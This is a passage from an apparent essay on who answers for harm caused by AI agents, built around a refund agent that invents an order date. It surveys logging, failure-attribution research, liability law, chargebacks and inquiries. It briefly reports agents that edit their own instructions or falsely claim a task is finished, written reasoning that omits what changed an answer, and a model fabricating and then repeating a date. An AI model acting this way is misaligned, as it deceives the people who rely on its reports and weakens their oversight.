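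Builders also need to protect the record from the agent. Shapira and colleagues found that an agent may alter its own instructions or wrongly report a task as finished. A builder should therefore keep the record where the agent cannot change it, and log what each tool returned instead of relying on the agent's summary.

Finally, the records have to last until somebody asks for them. The EU AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but only for high-risk systems. Suppose the developer deletes text after 30 days and the builder after 90. If the ICO first writes to them on 1 September, the developer has nothing left from June, and the builder loses another day of June's records every day it takes to reply. Deadlines for reporting incidents don't help if nobody has noticed an incident. A contract could require all four companies to keep records for the same period, and to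 stop deleting them as soon as one company reports an unusual pattern of complaints. The developer should also keep the old model version, since investigators may need to run it again.

### How reliably investigators can find the faulty step

Investigators with a complete trace still have to find the mistake in it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this called Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several AI components work together to answer practical questions, for example by searching the web and reading files. Three experts marked the component responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. This took them about 84 hours in total, and they were unsure of about 15 to 30 per cent of their initial judgements.

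Language models then looked for the same components and steps. Giving the model the whole log at once worked best for naming the component, and having it go through the log one step at a time worked best for finding the exact step, but neither approach was reliable.

Later methods do better, largely by working out how the steps depend on one another. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces suspected errors along those links. Chen and colleagues tested the value of fuller records by comparing complete traces of 220 failures with traces that contained only each component's output. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) includes a set of 1,140 much longer runs, averaging 156 steps.

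| Test | Failed runs | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best methods | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, best result | The same 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete traces | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, outputs only | The same 220 | 54% | 17% |
| Luo and colleagues, long runs | 1,140 | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The share of steps correctly identified on the original test more than tripled in less than a year and a half, so these figures may soon be out of date. For now, it is reasonable to use an automated investigator to find leads, but not to rely on its findings to impose a fine, because it names the wrong component in more than a quarter of cases, which could mean accusing the wrong company.

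Finding the correct step is harder in longer runs. The short runs in Who&When average about nine steps and the long ones about 52. The best system in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) found the correct step in 55.2 per cent of the short runs but only 29.3 per cent of the long ones. A refund decision might take a dozen steps, which would make it one of the easier cases.

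The way a company presents its records also affects how useful they are. Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same component without adding any information. For one older model, Claude Sonnet 4, this raised the share of correctly identified steps in the short runs from 20.6 to 48.4 per cent. The newer Claude Opus 5 gained only 2.4 percentage points. A company could comply fully with a request for "all logs" without helping investigators much, so a forum should ask for organised records.

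Some programs score much higher, but on errors that researchers inserted on purpose. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program that found the exact step in 90.9 per cent of such cases but in only 27.1 per cent of a set of natural failures. The inserted errors may contain cues that reveal where they are. The program still found 86.8 per cent of them after the researchers had hidden the task and masked the content words, so it could evidently find them without identifying what had gone wrong. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also identifies misleading cues in this collection of inserted errors, Who&When Pro. A regulator considering such a tool should ask how it performs on natural failures.

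Two thousand similar refusals are easier to investigate than one. Zhang and colleagues found that their methods were often wrong about individual runs, but all of them correctly identified the component that caused the most failures across many runs. An investigator who sampled 100 of the refusals and found a blank date in every one would not need to be certain why any particular claim was refused.

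The rule for choosing the decisive step can also determine who gets the blame. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues choose a later component if it was supposed to catch that mistake and did not. Both rules help engineers decide what to repair, but the second would be a perverse way for a forum to allocate blame. A builder whose date check malfunctioned would be responsible for the failure, while a builder that never wrote a check would leave the responsibility with the tool provider. Thompson's question of what each party could reasonably have done avoids this result, but a forum cannot answer it from a trace alone.

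*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failed run may support several valid explanations, depending on what the investigator thinks the right strategy was. In other cases, there isn't enough evidence to identify the cause. Zhu and Pu gave models traces that were identical whichever of two steps had caused the fault, so naming either step was a guess. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named one step every time, even though Zhu and Pu had instructed them to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. Claude Opus 5 named one in 12.5 per cent of cases, and in none when it was also instructed to rule out the alternatives first.

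*CARE* (2026), which is about customer-service agents, describes a more cautious procedure. For each confirmed failure, investigators assemble the full trace, the tool results, the instructions and any recent changes to them. Where possible, they rerun the case, changing the model, the instructions or the tool one at a time. If they cannot isolate the cause, they record several causes or none.

In the refund example, investigators could rerun the coat claim with the date in its old format, and the agent would pay the refund. They could also keep the new format but use a model that stops when a date is missing, and the agent would not wrongly refuse the claim. The two reruns would show that the wrongful refusal required both the format change and the model's guess, which is Thompson's causal test in practice. They would not show whether the tool provider or the developer had the better excuse.

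### What developers disclose

An outsider who cannot demand records depends on what companies publish. For the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues searched public documents for information about agents available at the end of 2025 and invited the developers to correct the findings. The researchers looked for eight kinds of information about safety, testing and social impact for each of the 30 agents, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Business agents, the group closest to the refund agent, had the largest share of gaps, at 66 per cent. Only four agents had a published safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it.

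Information about individual runs was also patchy. Ten agents gave detailed traces of their actions along with the model's visible reasoning, and six gave only summarised reasoning. For many business agents, public information did not show whether customers could monitor individual runs. Seven agents published stable identifying details that a website could verify, while six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. A tool provider might not realise that requests in its log from one of those six came from an agent.

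The Index also includes a real case that resembles the refund agent's scattered records. HubSpot, a business software company, lets its customers build agents from templates. Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent as a joint product of the platform and the business, neither of which can fully see what the other contributed. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect the model's behaviour.

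A company may keep detailed traces and publish nothing about them, so a gap in the Index does not mean that it has no records. The Index also leaves out specialised agents, such as one that only decides refunds. Still, only four of the 30 agents' developers sent substantive comments when the researchers asked for corrections. If companies so rarely give a substantive answer to a request, a forum will usually need the power to require an account.

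### Whether an agent can explain itself

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a trace can preserve that text. A forum could read it to find the reason for each refusal, but the text may not reliably describe what led to the decision.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. It did in 25 per cent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. Newer models have replaced both and may have different rates, but the experiment shows that reasoning can be fluent and plausible while leaving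 out what changed the answer.

An explanation that a model writes after the event deserves even less trust. The model generates it from the text in its context, without using a record of its earlier computation. That is why the retailer's chatbot could only repeat the invented date when the customer complained.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping. If the trace of the coat claim included "no order date supplied, assume 2 April", investigators would have an excellent lead, which they could confirm by looking for the blank field. The absence of such words would not prove that the date was genuine. Rerunning the claim with the correct date is a better test than reading the trace, because it shows whether the date changes the decision, regardless of what the model writes.

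An agent's explanation, even if accurate, becomes an account in Bovens's sense only when someone at the retailer has checked it, presented it as the company's own and accepted the consequences if it is wrong. A manager who just forwards the chatbot's answer to the ICO has done none of these things.

### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. Kun notes that disclosure for accountability can conflict with intellectual property, privacy and safety. The builder's most valuable asset may be its instructions to the model. A detailed description of a weakness could help people exploit it, for example by sending the agent claims with the date removed. The traces contain customers' names, purchases and complaints.

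These are strong objections to publishing the records, but a company can instead give the records to a forum in confidence. The EU's highest court took this approach in February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the assessment had used her data. If a company believes that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs those secrets against the customer's right to an explanation and decides how much the customer may see. The ruling applies across the EU but does not bind British courts.

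A forum would not need most of the secrets. The developer can identify the version that ran in June and provide its tests on missing information without handing over the model. The builder can show the part of its code that reads dates and keep the rest private.

Confidentiality stops people from challenging evidence they are not allowed to see. Suppose the developer privately gives the regulator a copy of a warning about missing dates that it says it sent to the builder in March. The builder may have a good answer, perhaps that the warning concerned a different model, but it can give it only if it sees the document. English courts sometimes deal with this by restricting sensitive documents to a "confidentiality ring" of named lawyers and experts. A regulator could do something similar and then publish its findings without the documents, so that customers at least learn which company did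 what.

Deleting all the content from a trace to protect privacy would also delete the explanation, so the builder needs to be more selective. Zhu and Pu's results suggest that a much smaller record can be enough. When they kept only the identity of each component, its decisions, the sources of its information and the result of the final check, the models found the original step between 86.1 and 100 per cent of the time. The builder could also replace each customer's name with a code, and the retailer could keep the list that links codes to names. A customer who complained in September could then still find out what had happened to her claim in June.

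## Courts and dispute bodies set up by contract

The customer who wanted her money back for the coat has a good case in court. She asked well within the refund period, and to claim breach of contract she only has to show that the retailer broke its own terms.

Her claim is only against the retailer. If the retailer wants its suppliers to share the cost, it has to claim against them, which English procedure allows within the same case. The agent builder would face a claim for breach of contract and could then claim against the tool provider and the model developer. A court can therefore hear from every company in the chain, but only if each one thinks a claim against its supplier is worth the trouble.

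### How a court obtains an account

Courts have strong powers to make people explain themselves. In a larger English case, each side normally has to disclose documents that harm its case as well as those that help it. The builder might have to hand over an email in which an engineer asked for time to write a date check, and the retailer's lawyers could question that engineer in the witness box. In the US, lawyers can also question witnesses under oath before the trial. Courts also meet Lindberg's condition that a forum can penalise a failure to answer, because a party can lose its case for hiding or destroying evidence.

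A court uses few of these powers in a £60 claim, because each side in a small claim usually produces only the documents it relies on. The retailer can also end the case by paying the customer the £60 she claimed, even on the morning of the hearing, and the court then never learns that a date format changed.

Even a full judgment may explain very little about the AI system. In the Air Canada case, the Canadian tribunal noted that the airline had given it no information about the nature of its chatbot. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) recounts the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded the passenger about C$800, without requiring anyone to say who built the chatbot or why it gave the wrong advice.

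### Rulings on deployers and vendors

An AI agent cannot own property or pay damages, so courts have to attribute its actions to a person or company. According to Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*, the difficult part is deciding which one.

Courts have found it easiest to hold companies liable when they offer AI to the public under their own name. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries it shows with search results. Google develops the AI and runs the search engine, so it had no supplier to blame. The court rejected the defence that users could check the summaries and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. Schneier thinks the ruling could be devastating for the feature if it holds, because tests found mistakes about 10 per cent of the time.

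Most claims against vendors have not got past the early stages. Derek Mobley, who had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs, sued Workday, whose software many of the employers used to screen applicants. PYMNTS, a payments news service, reports that the court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday's tool functioned as an agent of the employers. Workday could therefore be liable as well as the employers. But American discrimination statutes expressly cover an employer's agents, so the same reasoning might not help a customer denied a refund by a vendor's software.

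In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to go ahead from a mother whose teenage son killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. They included a claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether a company that supplies a model for another company's chatbot is liable for what the chatbot does. Florida's attorney general has since made similar product liability arguments in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

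### The defence that the AI acted by itself

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, rules out the argument that Air Canada tried. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend a civil claim by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault.

The legislative analysis reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025) illustrates the law with a company that makes navigation software for driverless cars. The company skips construction-zone tests to save money, and a car using its software accelerates into an unmarked road closure and injures a pedestrian. The company can't avoid liability by saying that the software decided to accelerate. It can argue that the carmaker should have fitted a manual override, and the court can take the carmaker's fault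 into account. The analysis calls the law largely pre-emptive, because no court had yet tested the autonomy defence.

If the refund case came before a California court, AB 316 would stop the developer from blaming the model, but the developer could still blame the builder for the missing date check. The law might not restrict the tool provider, since a company that only runs an order database has not developed, modified or used AI. The tool provider could therefore try to argue that the model's guess was an independent cause of the refusals.

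Anita Srinivasan, in a technology law journal, objects that such laws assume one developer and one deployer. When an agent from one company passes work to agents from two others, AB 316 does not determine how the three divide liability. She wants legislators to choose a rule, such as presuming that the developer of the agent that handed out the work is mainly responsible. Courts also need evidence of what passed between the agents to divide fault, but Srinivasan points out that most of these systems don't record it.

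US regulators also reject the idea that agents act for themselves. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) reports a September speech by Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Ferguson said that where companies had described systems as beyond human control, later reviews of the audit trails showed the systems were carrying out somebody's instructions. This is a good reason for forums to be cautious about accepting such claims. It doesn't settle the refund example, in which the retailer told the agent to decide claims but nobody told it to invent dates.

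### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes companies liable for defective products without proof of fault and expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed this date from "after 9 December". Without the correction, a product first sold on 9 December would have been covered by neither the new rules nor the old ones, which cover products sold before that day.

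Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December, and some are late. Germany's new law covers apps, software and AI systems from that date, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline, as Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung*. A directive normally binds private companies only through national law, so without a new law, an Austrian court would have to interpret the existing statute to fit the directive as far as its wording allowed.

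The directive would not cover the 2,000 customers' refused refunds even if the customers lived in Berlin. It covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work.

A different failure of the same kind would qualify. Suppose an app's agent is meant to delete photographs older than ten years from a customer's storage. An outside service changes its date format, the model fills in the missing dates wrongly, and the agent deletes last summer's wedding pictures. The customer could claim against the company that made the app. If a defect in the model made the app defective, she could also claim against the model developer, because the model is a component. The service that supplied the dates might be liable on the same basis. Liability would be joint and several, and a company that paid her could then claim against the others.

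The directive also gives her a way to get an account. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the app company to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in a form that is easy to understand. The company could not satisfy such an order by sending her 40,000 lines of raw logs. If it fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the app was defective. The court can also presume that the app was defective, or that the defect caused her harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions, but only with evidence.

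Component makers still have a defence that could reopen the dispute over blame. The model developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the app's design, for instance because the app did not check for missing dates. The app company cannot use the developer's mistake in the same way, because another company's contribution does not reduce what it owes the customer. The customer is therefore well protected as long as the app company is solvent, even if nobody establishes what the developer did.

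The European Commission proposed a second EU directive, for claims based on fault, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI system did. Because it relied on national fault rules, it could have covered some kinds of loss that the product directive leaves out. It would have done little for the refund customers, who already have a simple claim in contract, but more for the retailer, which is trying to prove a claim against a distant model developer.

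### Whether ordinary liability law is enough

The withdrawal left Europe relying more heavily on ordinary national law, as most of the US does. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), the legal scholar Maarten Herbosch argues that today's agents resemble traditional products more than people assume, so negligence and product liability law need adjusting rather than replacing. His longer article, *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), traces the opposing view, that existing law can't cope, to "technological exceptionalism", the belief that a disruptive technology must need new law.

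Herbosch starts from the premise that a profit-seeking company will pay for a precaution if it costs less than the compensation the company would otherwise expect to pay. The developer can usually prevent harm most cheaply, because it chooses the training data, the design and the safeguards. Users should be liable when they understood the risk, like a doctor who relies on a diagnostic tool despite knowing its error rate. If developers had to pay for that kind of misuse, they might withhold tools that are imperfect but useful.

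Under the Learned Hand test in American negligence law, named after a judge, a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Suppose the builder could have written the date check for £2,000, and each year there was a one in ten chance of an unannounced format change that would cause £120,000 of harm. The expected harm is £12,000 a year, so leaving out the check was careless.

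For the developer, the result of the same test depends on how many retailers are counted. If training the model to stop guessing costs £1 million, that is far more than the expected harm to one retailer, which is £12,000 a year. But if 500 retailers run the same risk, the expected harm is £6 million a year and the training is worthwhile. A court that hears a single retailer's case may consider only the £12,000.

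Causation is harder to prove, as Herbosch accepts, because nobody can be sure that a better-trained model would have stopped at this blank date. He suggests borrowing from medical negligence, where some courts award damages for a patient's lost chance of recovery. If careful training would have prevented three guesses in four, the customer could recover £45 of her £60 from the developer. Some courts resist this approach. In 2005, Britain's highest court refused to apply it to a patient whose doctor had missed his cancer.

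Herbosch also wants to change product liability. American law makes manufacturers liable for manufacturing defects, such as a cracked component, even if they took reasonable care, but usually makes them liable for design defects only if a safer design was reasonable. Courts would normally treat a fault that comes from training as a design defect. Herbosch would treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, so that the developer is liable even if it took reasonable care.

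Other lawyers think the law has more gaps. Rossini identified essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers, in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (December 2026). Weil supports using liability to control AI companies but thinks current law is too weak to do so, as he argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026). In a Bloomberg report summarised in Stanciuc's *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026), he said that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable". The main US hacking law, for instance, requires proof of intent, and a company whose agent breaks into a computer unprompted may not have intended anything.

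Financial loss is another gap, and it matters more for the refund example. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that courts should widen the duty of care to cover economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. A clerk who made up order dates to refuse refunds would be committing something close to fraud, so a model's invented dates might qualify. Ramakrishnan also wants negligence law to adopt a malfunction doctrine like the one in product liability, which lets a court infer a defect from the way a product failed. A claimant could then win without finding the exact flaw in the model.

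The law on component suppliers offers a way to decide when a developer should pay. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) draws several factors from it, including each company's expertise, the stage at which a precaution would be most efficient, whether the supplier should have foreseen the specific use, and how far the supplier took part in the outcome. In the refund example, the developer had the most expertise about the model but may never have heard of the retailer. It would have a much weaker case against paying if it had helped adapt the model for refund decisions.

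The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. Herbosch concedes that existing law does not fully give developers the right incentives, and his proposal on training data would make a considerable difference. They disagree on whether judges, who tend to be slow, can be left to make the changes. A children's rights group that supported AB 316 complained that courts had taken 25 years to apply ordinary product liability to Amazon's marketplace. Ordinary law is good enough to get the coat customer her £60 from the retailer, but on present evidence it is not a dependable way to make a model developer explain itself to people it has no contract with.

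In the United States, the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new regulation, while members of Congress want to change what people can sue for. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

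The proposed AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue over defective AI systems. According to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a deployer could ask the court to dismiss it from a case if the developer was available and solvent. That would bring the developer into court, but it could also remove from the case the only company that knows why nobody reviewed the small claims.

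### How contracts change who pays

Contracts between businesses often cap what one can recover from another, so one company can be left with most of the cost even after a court divides the fault among several. Suppose a court assigns 40 per cent of the fault to the retailer, 30 per cent to the builder, 20 per cent to the tool provider and 10 per cent to the developer. The retailer has paid the customers and accepted each supplier's standard terms, including the caps in the table.

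| Company | Share of fault | Share of £120,000 | Cap on the retailer's claim | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 40% | £48,000 | – | £98,000 |
| Agent builder | 30% | £36,000 | £15,000 | £15,000 |
| Tool provider | 20% | £24,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Model developer | 10% | £12,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

Without the caps, the retailer would recover £72,000. With them it recovers £22,000, so it bears 82 per cent of the cost despite being 40 per cent at fault. It could recover even less in practice, because its suppliers would argue that it had owed the refunds all along and could claim only the extra costs of the failure, such as staff time and compensation.

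The caps also affect whether companies take precautions. Without a cap, the builder's 30 per cent share of the expected £12,000 annual loss is £3,600, so the £2,000 date check would save it money. With a cap of £15,000 and the same one in ten chance of a loss, the builder expects to lose only £1,500 a year and saves money by leaving the check out.

English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap in a company's standard terms, although they are less likely to do so when both businesses had a fair chance to negotiate. The EU directive prevents companies from limiting by contract what they owe an injured person, but it mostly leaves claims between companies to national law. It also confirms that a manufacturer can waive its claim against a small software supplier. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would void contracts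 that force others to indemnify the developers of the most advanced models. An indemnity makes the customer pay the developer's liabilities, so a rule against indemnities would not necessarily remove a cap on the retailer's own claim.

### Small claims and group actions

Few of the 2,000 customers would get as far as a judgment. The American judge Richard Posner wrote that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30", and £60 is not much more of a reason to sue. In England, the fees to start a £60 claim and have it heard total roughly £60. The winner normally recovers the fees, but isn't compensated for the time spent on the forms.

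A group action lets customers share the cost of evidence. An expert who charges £10,000 to examine the traces is too expensive for one customer but costs 2,000 customers £5 each. The larger claim also justifies full disclosure, and the retailer can no longer end the case by paying one person £60. With £120,000 at stake, the retailer has more reason to bring in its suppliers.

Combining claims can also reveal a shared supplier that no single claimant would notice. Many different employers rejected Mobley, and they all used the same screening software. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim. Similarly, customers of 500 retailers might discover that the dates they complained about all came from one model.

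The rules on group actions vary by country. American class actions can include everyone affected unless they opt out, but many companies' terms require customers to go to private arbitration individually. The US Supreme Court upheld such a clause in 2011, in a dispute over about $30 of sales tax on a mobile phone offer. The Future of Life Institute's bill would allow class actions and bar forced arbitration for the claims it covers. EU countries must let approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of groups. England has no general opt-out procedure for consumer claims, and in 2021 the UK Supreme Court stopped a claim against Google on behalf of millions of iPhone users, partly because each person's loss would need separate proof. The refund customers could prove their losses more easily, because the retailer's records show what it owes each of them.

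### Card-payment disputes

Card companies have a much cheaper way to deal with £60. If the customer paid by card, she can ask her bank for a chargeback, which reverses the payment. Visa, Mastercard and other card networks write the rules. These bind the customer's bank and the bank that handles the retailer's card payments, and the retailer's bank binds the retailer by contract. The details differ between networks, but a dispute usually runs as follows:

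1. The customer complains to her bank, in many cases within 120 days of the payment or the expected delivery.
2. Her bank decides which category of dispute applies, such as goods that never arrived or a refund that the shop failed to make.
3. If her evidence fits the category, the bank takes the money back from the retailer's bank, which takes it from the retailer.
4. The retailer accepts the loss or sends evidence against the claim within a few weeks.
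5. If the two banks still disagree, the network can decide, and the losing side usually pays a fee.

The rules of evidence are simple. Each category has a list of what the customer must show and what the retailer can send in reply, such as proof of delivery or a copy of its refund policy. Nobody cross-examines witnesses. These rules work surprisingly well in the coat case, because the bank has its own record of the payment on 9 June. The retailer's reply would probably repeat the invented order date of 2 April, but a bank clerk could see that the customer paid more than two months later.

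A retailer sued in court keeps the £60 until the customer wins, but in a chargeback it can lose the money near the start and then have to argue to get it back, which gives it a good reason to respond. The rules also set in advance who bears other losses. If a thief uses a stolen card online, the retailer often bears the loss, but the loss normally passes to the customer's bank if the retailer used an approved identity check.

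The networks penalise shops more heavily if they have too many disputes. Suppose the retailer takes 20,000 card payments in a month and customers start chargebacks on 300 of them. That is a dispute rate of 1.5 per cent, around the level at which networks begin to demand improvements and charge extra fees. If the rate stays high, the retailer's bank can end the contract. Mastercard keeps a list of shops that banks have dropped, and an entry normally lasts five years. A retailer that cannot take cards may soon have no online business, so this threat could make it switch off the refund agent sooner than a lawsuit would.

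Chargebacks can be unfair to shops, since some customers dispute purchases they received. They also give customers less security than a court does. In the UK a chargeback is part of the card networks' rules and not a legal right, so a customer whose bank declines to pursue one cannot appeal to the network. She may have a legal claim against her credit card issuer, but generally only if the item cost more than £100.

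### Purchases made by agents

Chargeback categories are based on the idea that a person either made a purchase or did not. A customer whose own agent buys the wrong coat gave it permission to shop but never chose that coat. Schneier discusses this problem in relation to a partnership between Visa and OpenAI to build agents that make purchases. He asks whether Visa will take responsibility when an agent buys something its user doesn't want, and why anyone would trust the system if it won't.

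Signed payment mandates are meant to supply the evidence for such disputes. Google published one system, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025 with support from more than 60 companies, including Mastercard and American Express. In its first version, the customer can sign an "intent mandate" that sets out what the agent may buy while she is away. If she is present, the shop signs a "cart mandate" listing the exact goods and price, and she approves it. A third record shows the bank and the card network that an agent took part.

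The protocol provides evidence and leaves the networks to decide who pays. The table applies ordinary chargeback principles to a customer who has authorised her agent to buy a size 12 blue coat for up to £100.

| What goes wrong | What the signed records show | Who is mainly at fault | Whether a chargeback reaches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop sends a red coat | The shop agreed to sell a blue one | Shop | Yes |
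| The agent pays £140 | The price broke the limit | Agent builder; also the shop, if it could see the limit | The shop only |
| The agent buys a coat for a 12-year-old | The purchase fits the words of the mandate | Agent builder or model developer | No |
| The customer changes her mind | The agent did as she asked | Nobody | No, but she may have a right to return it |

A good mandate can clear the shop of blame without making anyone else pay. In the third case, the shop sold exactly what the agent ordered, and the companies behind the agent's mistake are not parties to the dispute. The customer bears the loss unless her bank or the agent's builder chooses to cover it.

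The card networks have begun applying their own rules to agent builders. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, requires builders to register their agents and gives each agent a payment credential with limits. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published that October, lets shops recognise agents that Visa has approved. A network that admits an agent can also exclude it, so a builder whose agent kept buying children's coats for adults could lose access to card payments. The network could also make registered builders pay for such mistakes, but only if it writes a rule requiring them to.

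### Who is outside the contract

Chargebacks show that a private body can do a lot with quick decisions and a serious threat, but may learn little in the process. The table compares a dispute over the coat with Bovens's seven elements.

| Element | In a chargeback over the coat |
|---|---|
| Actor and forum | The retailer answers to the banks and, if they disagree, to the network |
| Obligation | Contractual; a retailer that does not reply usually loses |
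| Explanation and justification | Thin: documents that fit the category |
| The actor's own conduct | The refusal, but not the decision to stop reviewing small claims |
| Questions | Hardly any: the two sides exchange documents |
| Judgement | By the banks, then the network, under its rules |
| Consequences | Loss of the £60, fees and possibly expulsion |

The builder, the tool provider and the developer are not parties to the contract, so the network cannot question them about the missing check, the format change or the guess. The retailer can try to pass its losses on to them, but the liability caps in its contracts still apply. The contract also doesn't cover customers who paid by bank transfer. If 300 customers get their money back through chargebacks, the other 1,700 may never hear about the refunds.

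Other industries use contracts to bind more of the parties in a chain. Since 1999 ICANN, the domain-name organisation, has required companies that sell names ending in .com to include a dispute policy in every customer's contract. A trade mark owner can then bring anyone who has registered such a name before an independent panel, even though the two have no contract with each other. The panel can cancel or transfer the name but cannot award damages. A large AI platform could similarly admit only builders and tool providers that agree to keep traces and answer to a common panel.

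Adjudication in British construction is a closer model, because building projects also involve long chains of contractors. Under a 1996 Act, either party to most construction contracts can take a dispute to an adjudicator at any time and normally get a decision within 28 days. The loser has to comply at once but can take the dispute to court or arbitration later. An adjudicator with technical training could order the refund agent's builder to produce the agent's trace while the developer still had the text of its requests.

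Such decisions are usually private, however, so one retailer could win a dispute over invented dates without the other 499 hearing of it. Suppliers would also have to agree to take part. Parliament imposed adjudication on the construction industry because main contractors had little reason to offer their subcontractors a quick way to claim against them. A model developer with thousands of customers has just as little reason to offer one to an agent builder with six employees.

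## Investigations after an incident and standing overseers

An adjudicator could tell the retailer and the agent builder within 28 days how to split the cost of the refused refunds. But she would have no reason to ask why four ordinary lapses combined without anyone noticing, or whether the same thing could happen again next month. An inquiry can investigate both. Thompson's idea of design responsibility, which is similar to Britain's Senior Managers Regime, starts with an inquiry and ends with named people whose job is to keep the structure sound.

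### From an inquiry to an overseer

Thompson wants an independent body to investigate the failure first and to separate individual mistakes from defects in the organisation's structure. An official who made a bad decision may have lacked the information to make a good one, and dismissing her would leave her successor in the same position. Named overseers would then monitor the structure and either correct it or recommend corrections. If they neglected this and the organisation failed again, the public would know whom to blame, however many people had contributed to the failure.

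Searching for whoever designed a faulty structure leads back to the problem of many hands, because an organisation usually acquires its structure through many decisions and omissions over many years. The people who knew about a defect may have had no power to correct it, and the people with the power may not have known about it, although Thompson thinks they often should have.

Thompson wants new offices for this work, not just an extra line in an existing manager's job description, and he admits the irony of dealing with many hands by creating more of them. Overseers must be independent and knowledgeable, so that they can't plead compulsion or ignorance. These requirements are in tension because, as Thompson explains in his 2017 chapter, overseers often learn about an organisation from friends inside it, so those who know more may be less independent.

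In the refund example, an inquiry might find that an employee of the tool provider forgot to announce the new date format, which is an individual mistake. It might also find that nobody at the four companies collected the suppliers' notices and compared them with what the agent needed. If the tool provider disciplined its employee and nothing else changed, the next unannounced change could do just as much damage.

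### Three American inquiries

Thompson tests the idea on three disasters. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created a commission of five Republicans and five Democrats. Its report became a bestseller but deliberately blamed no individual. A co-chair later said that a list of "bad actors" would have "blown the commission apart".

Thompson thinks this caution made the report less useful. The report blamed a "failure of imagination" and said information "was not shared", without identifying who had failed to share it. For example, the counterterrorism adviser Richard Clarke had less direct access to the president under George W. Bush than under Bill Clinton, and he accused Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, of not taking the threat seriously. Readers of the report could not tell whether Rice had neglected her duty, in which case the government needed a better adviser,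 or the reorganisation had cut off Clarke's warnings, in which case it needed a different chain of command. The commission's political membership was supposed to give it influence in Congress, but many of its recommendations led to no change. Thompson would have appointed experts and ordinary citizens instead of party figures.

The commission on the 2010 Gulf oil spill came closer to what Thompson wants. Most of its seven members were independent experts, and it reported in January 2011, less than nine months after the explosion. It traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by BP, which was drilling the well, Transocean, which owned the rig, and Halliburton, which had cemented the well. It also faulted the government for making one agency, the Minerals Management Service, responsible for both encouraging drilling and making it safe. Corruption made the agency worse, but Thompson thinks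 promotion would probably have overshadowed safety even without it. The government later split the agency into three.

Even with the duties separated, experts on drilling tend to come from the industry and share its outlook, so the commission proposed a citizens' advisory council that would include people living near the drilling. Thompson calls this horizontal oversight, in which the bodies have different tasks and neither supervises the other. They need rules about when to consult each other and whose decision prevails if they disagree.

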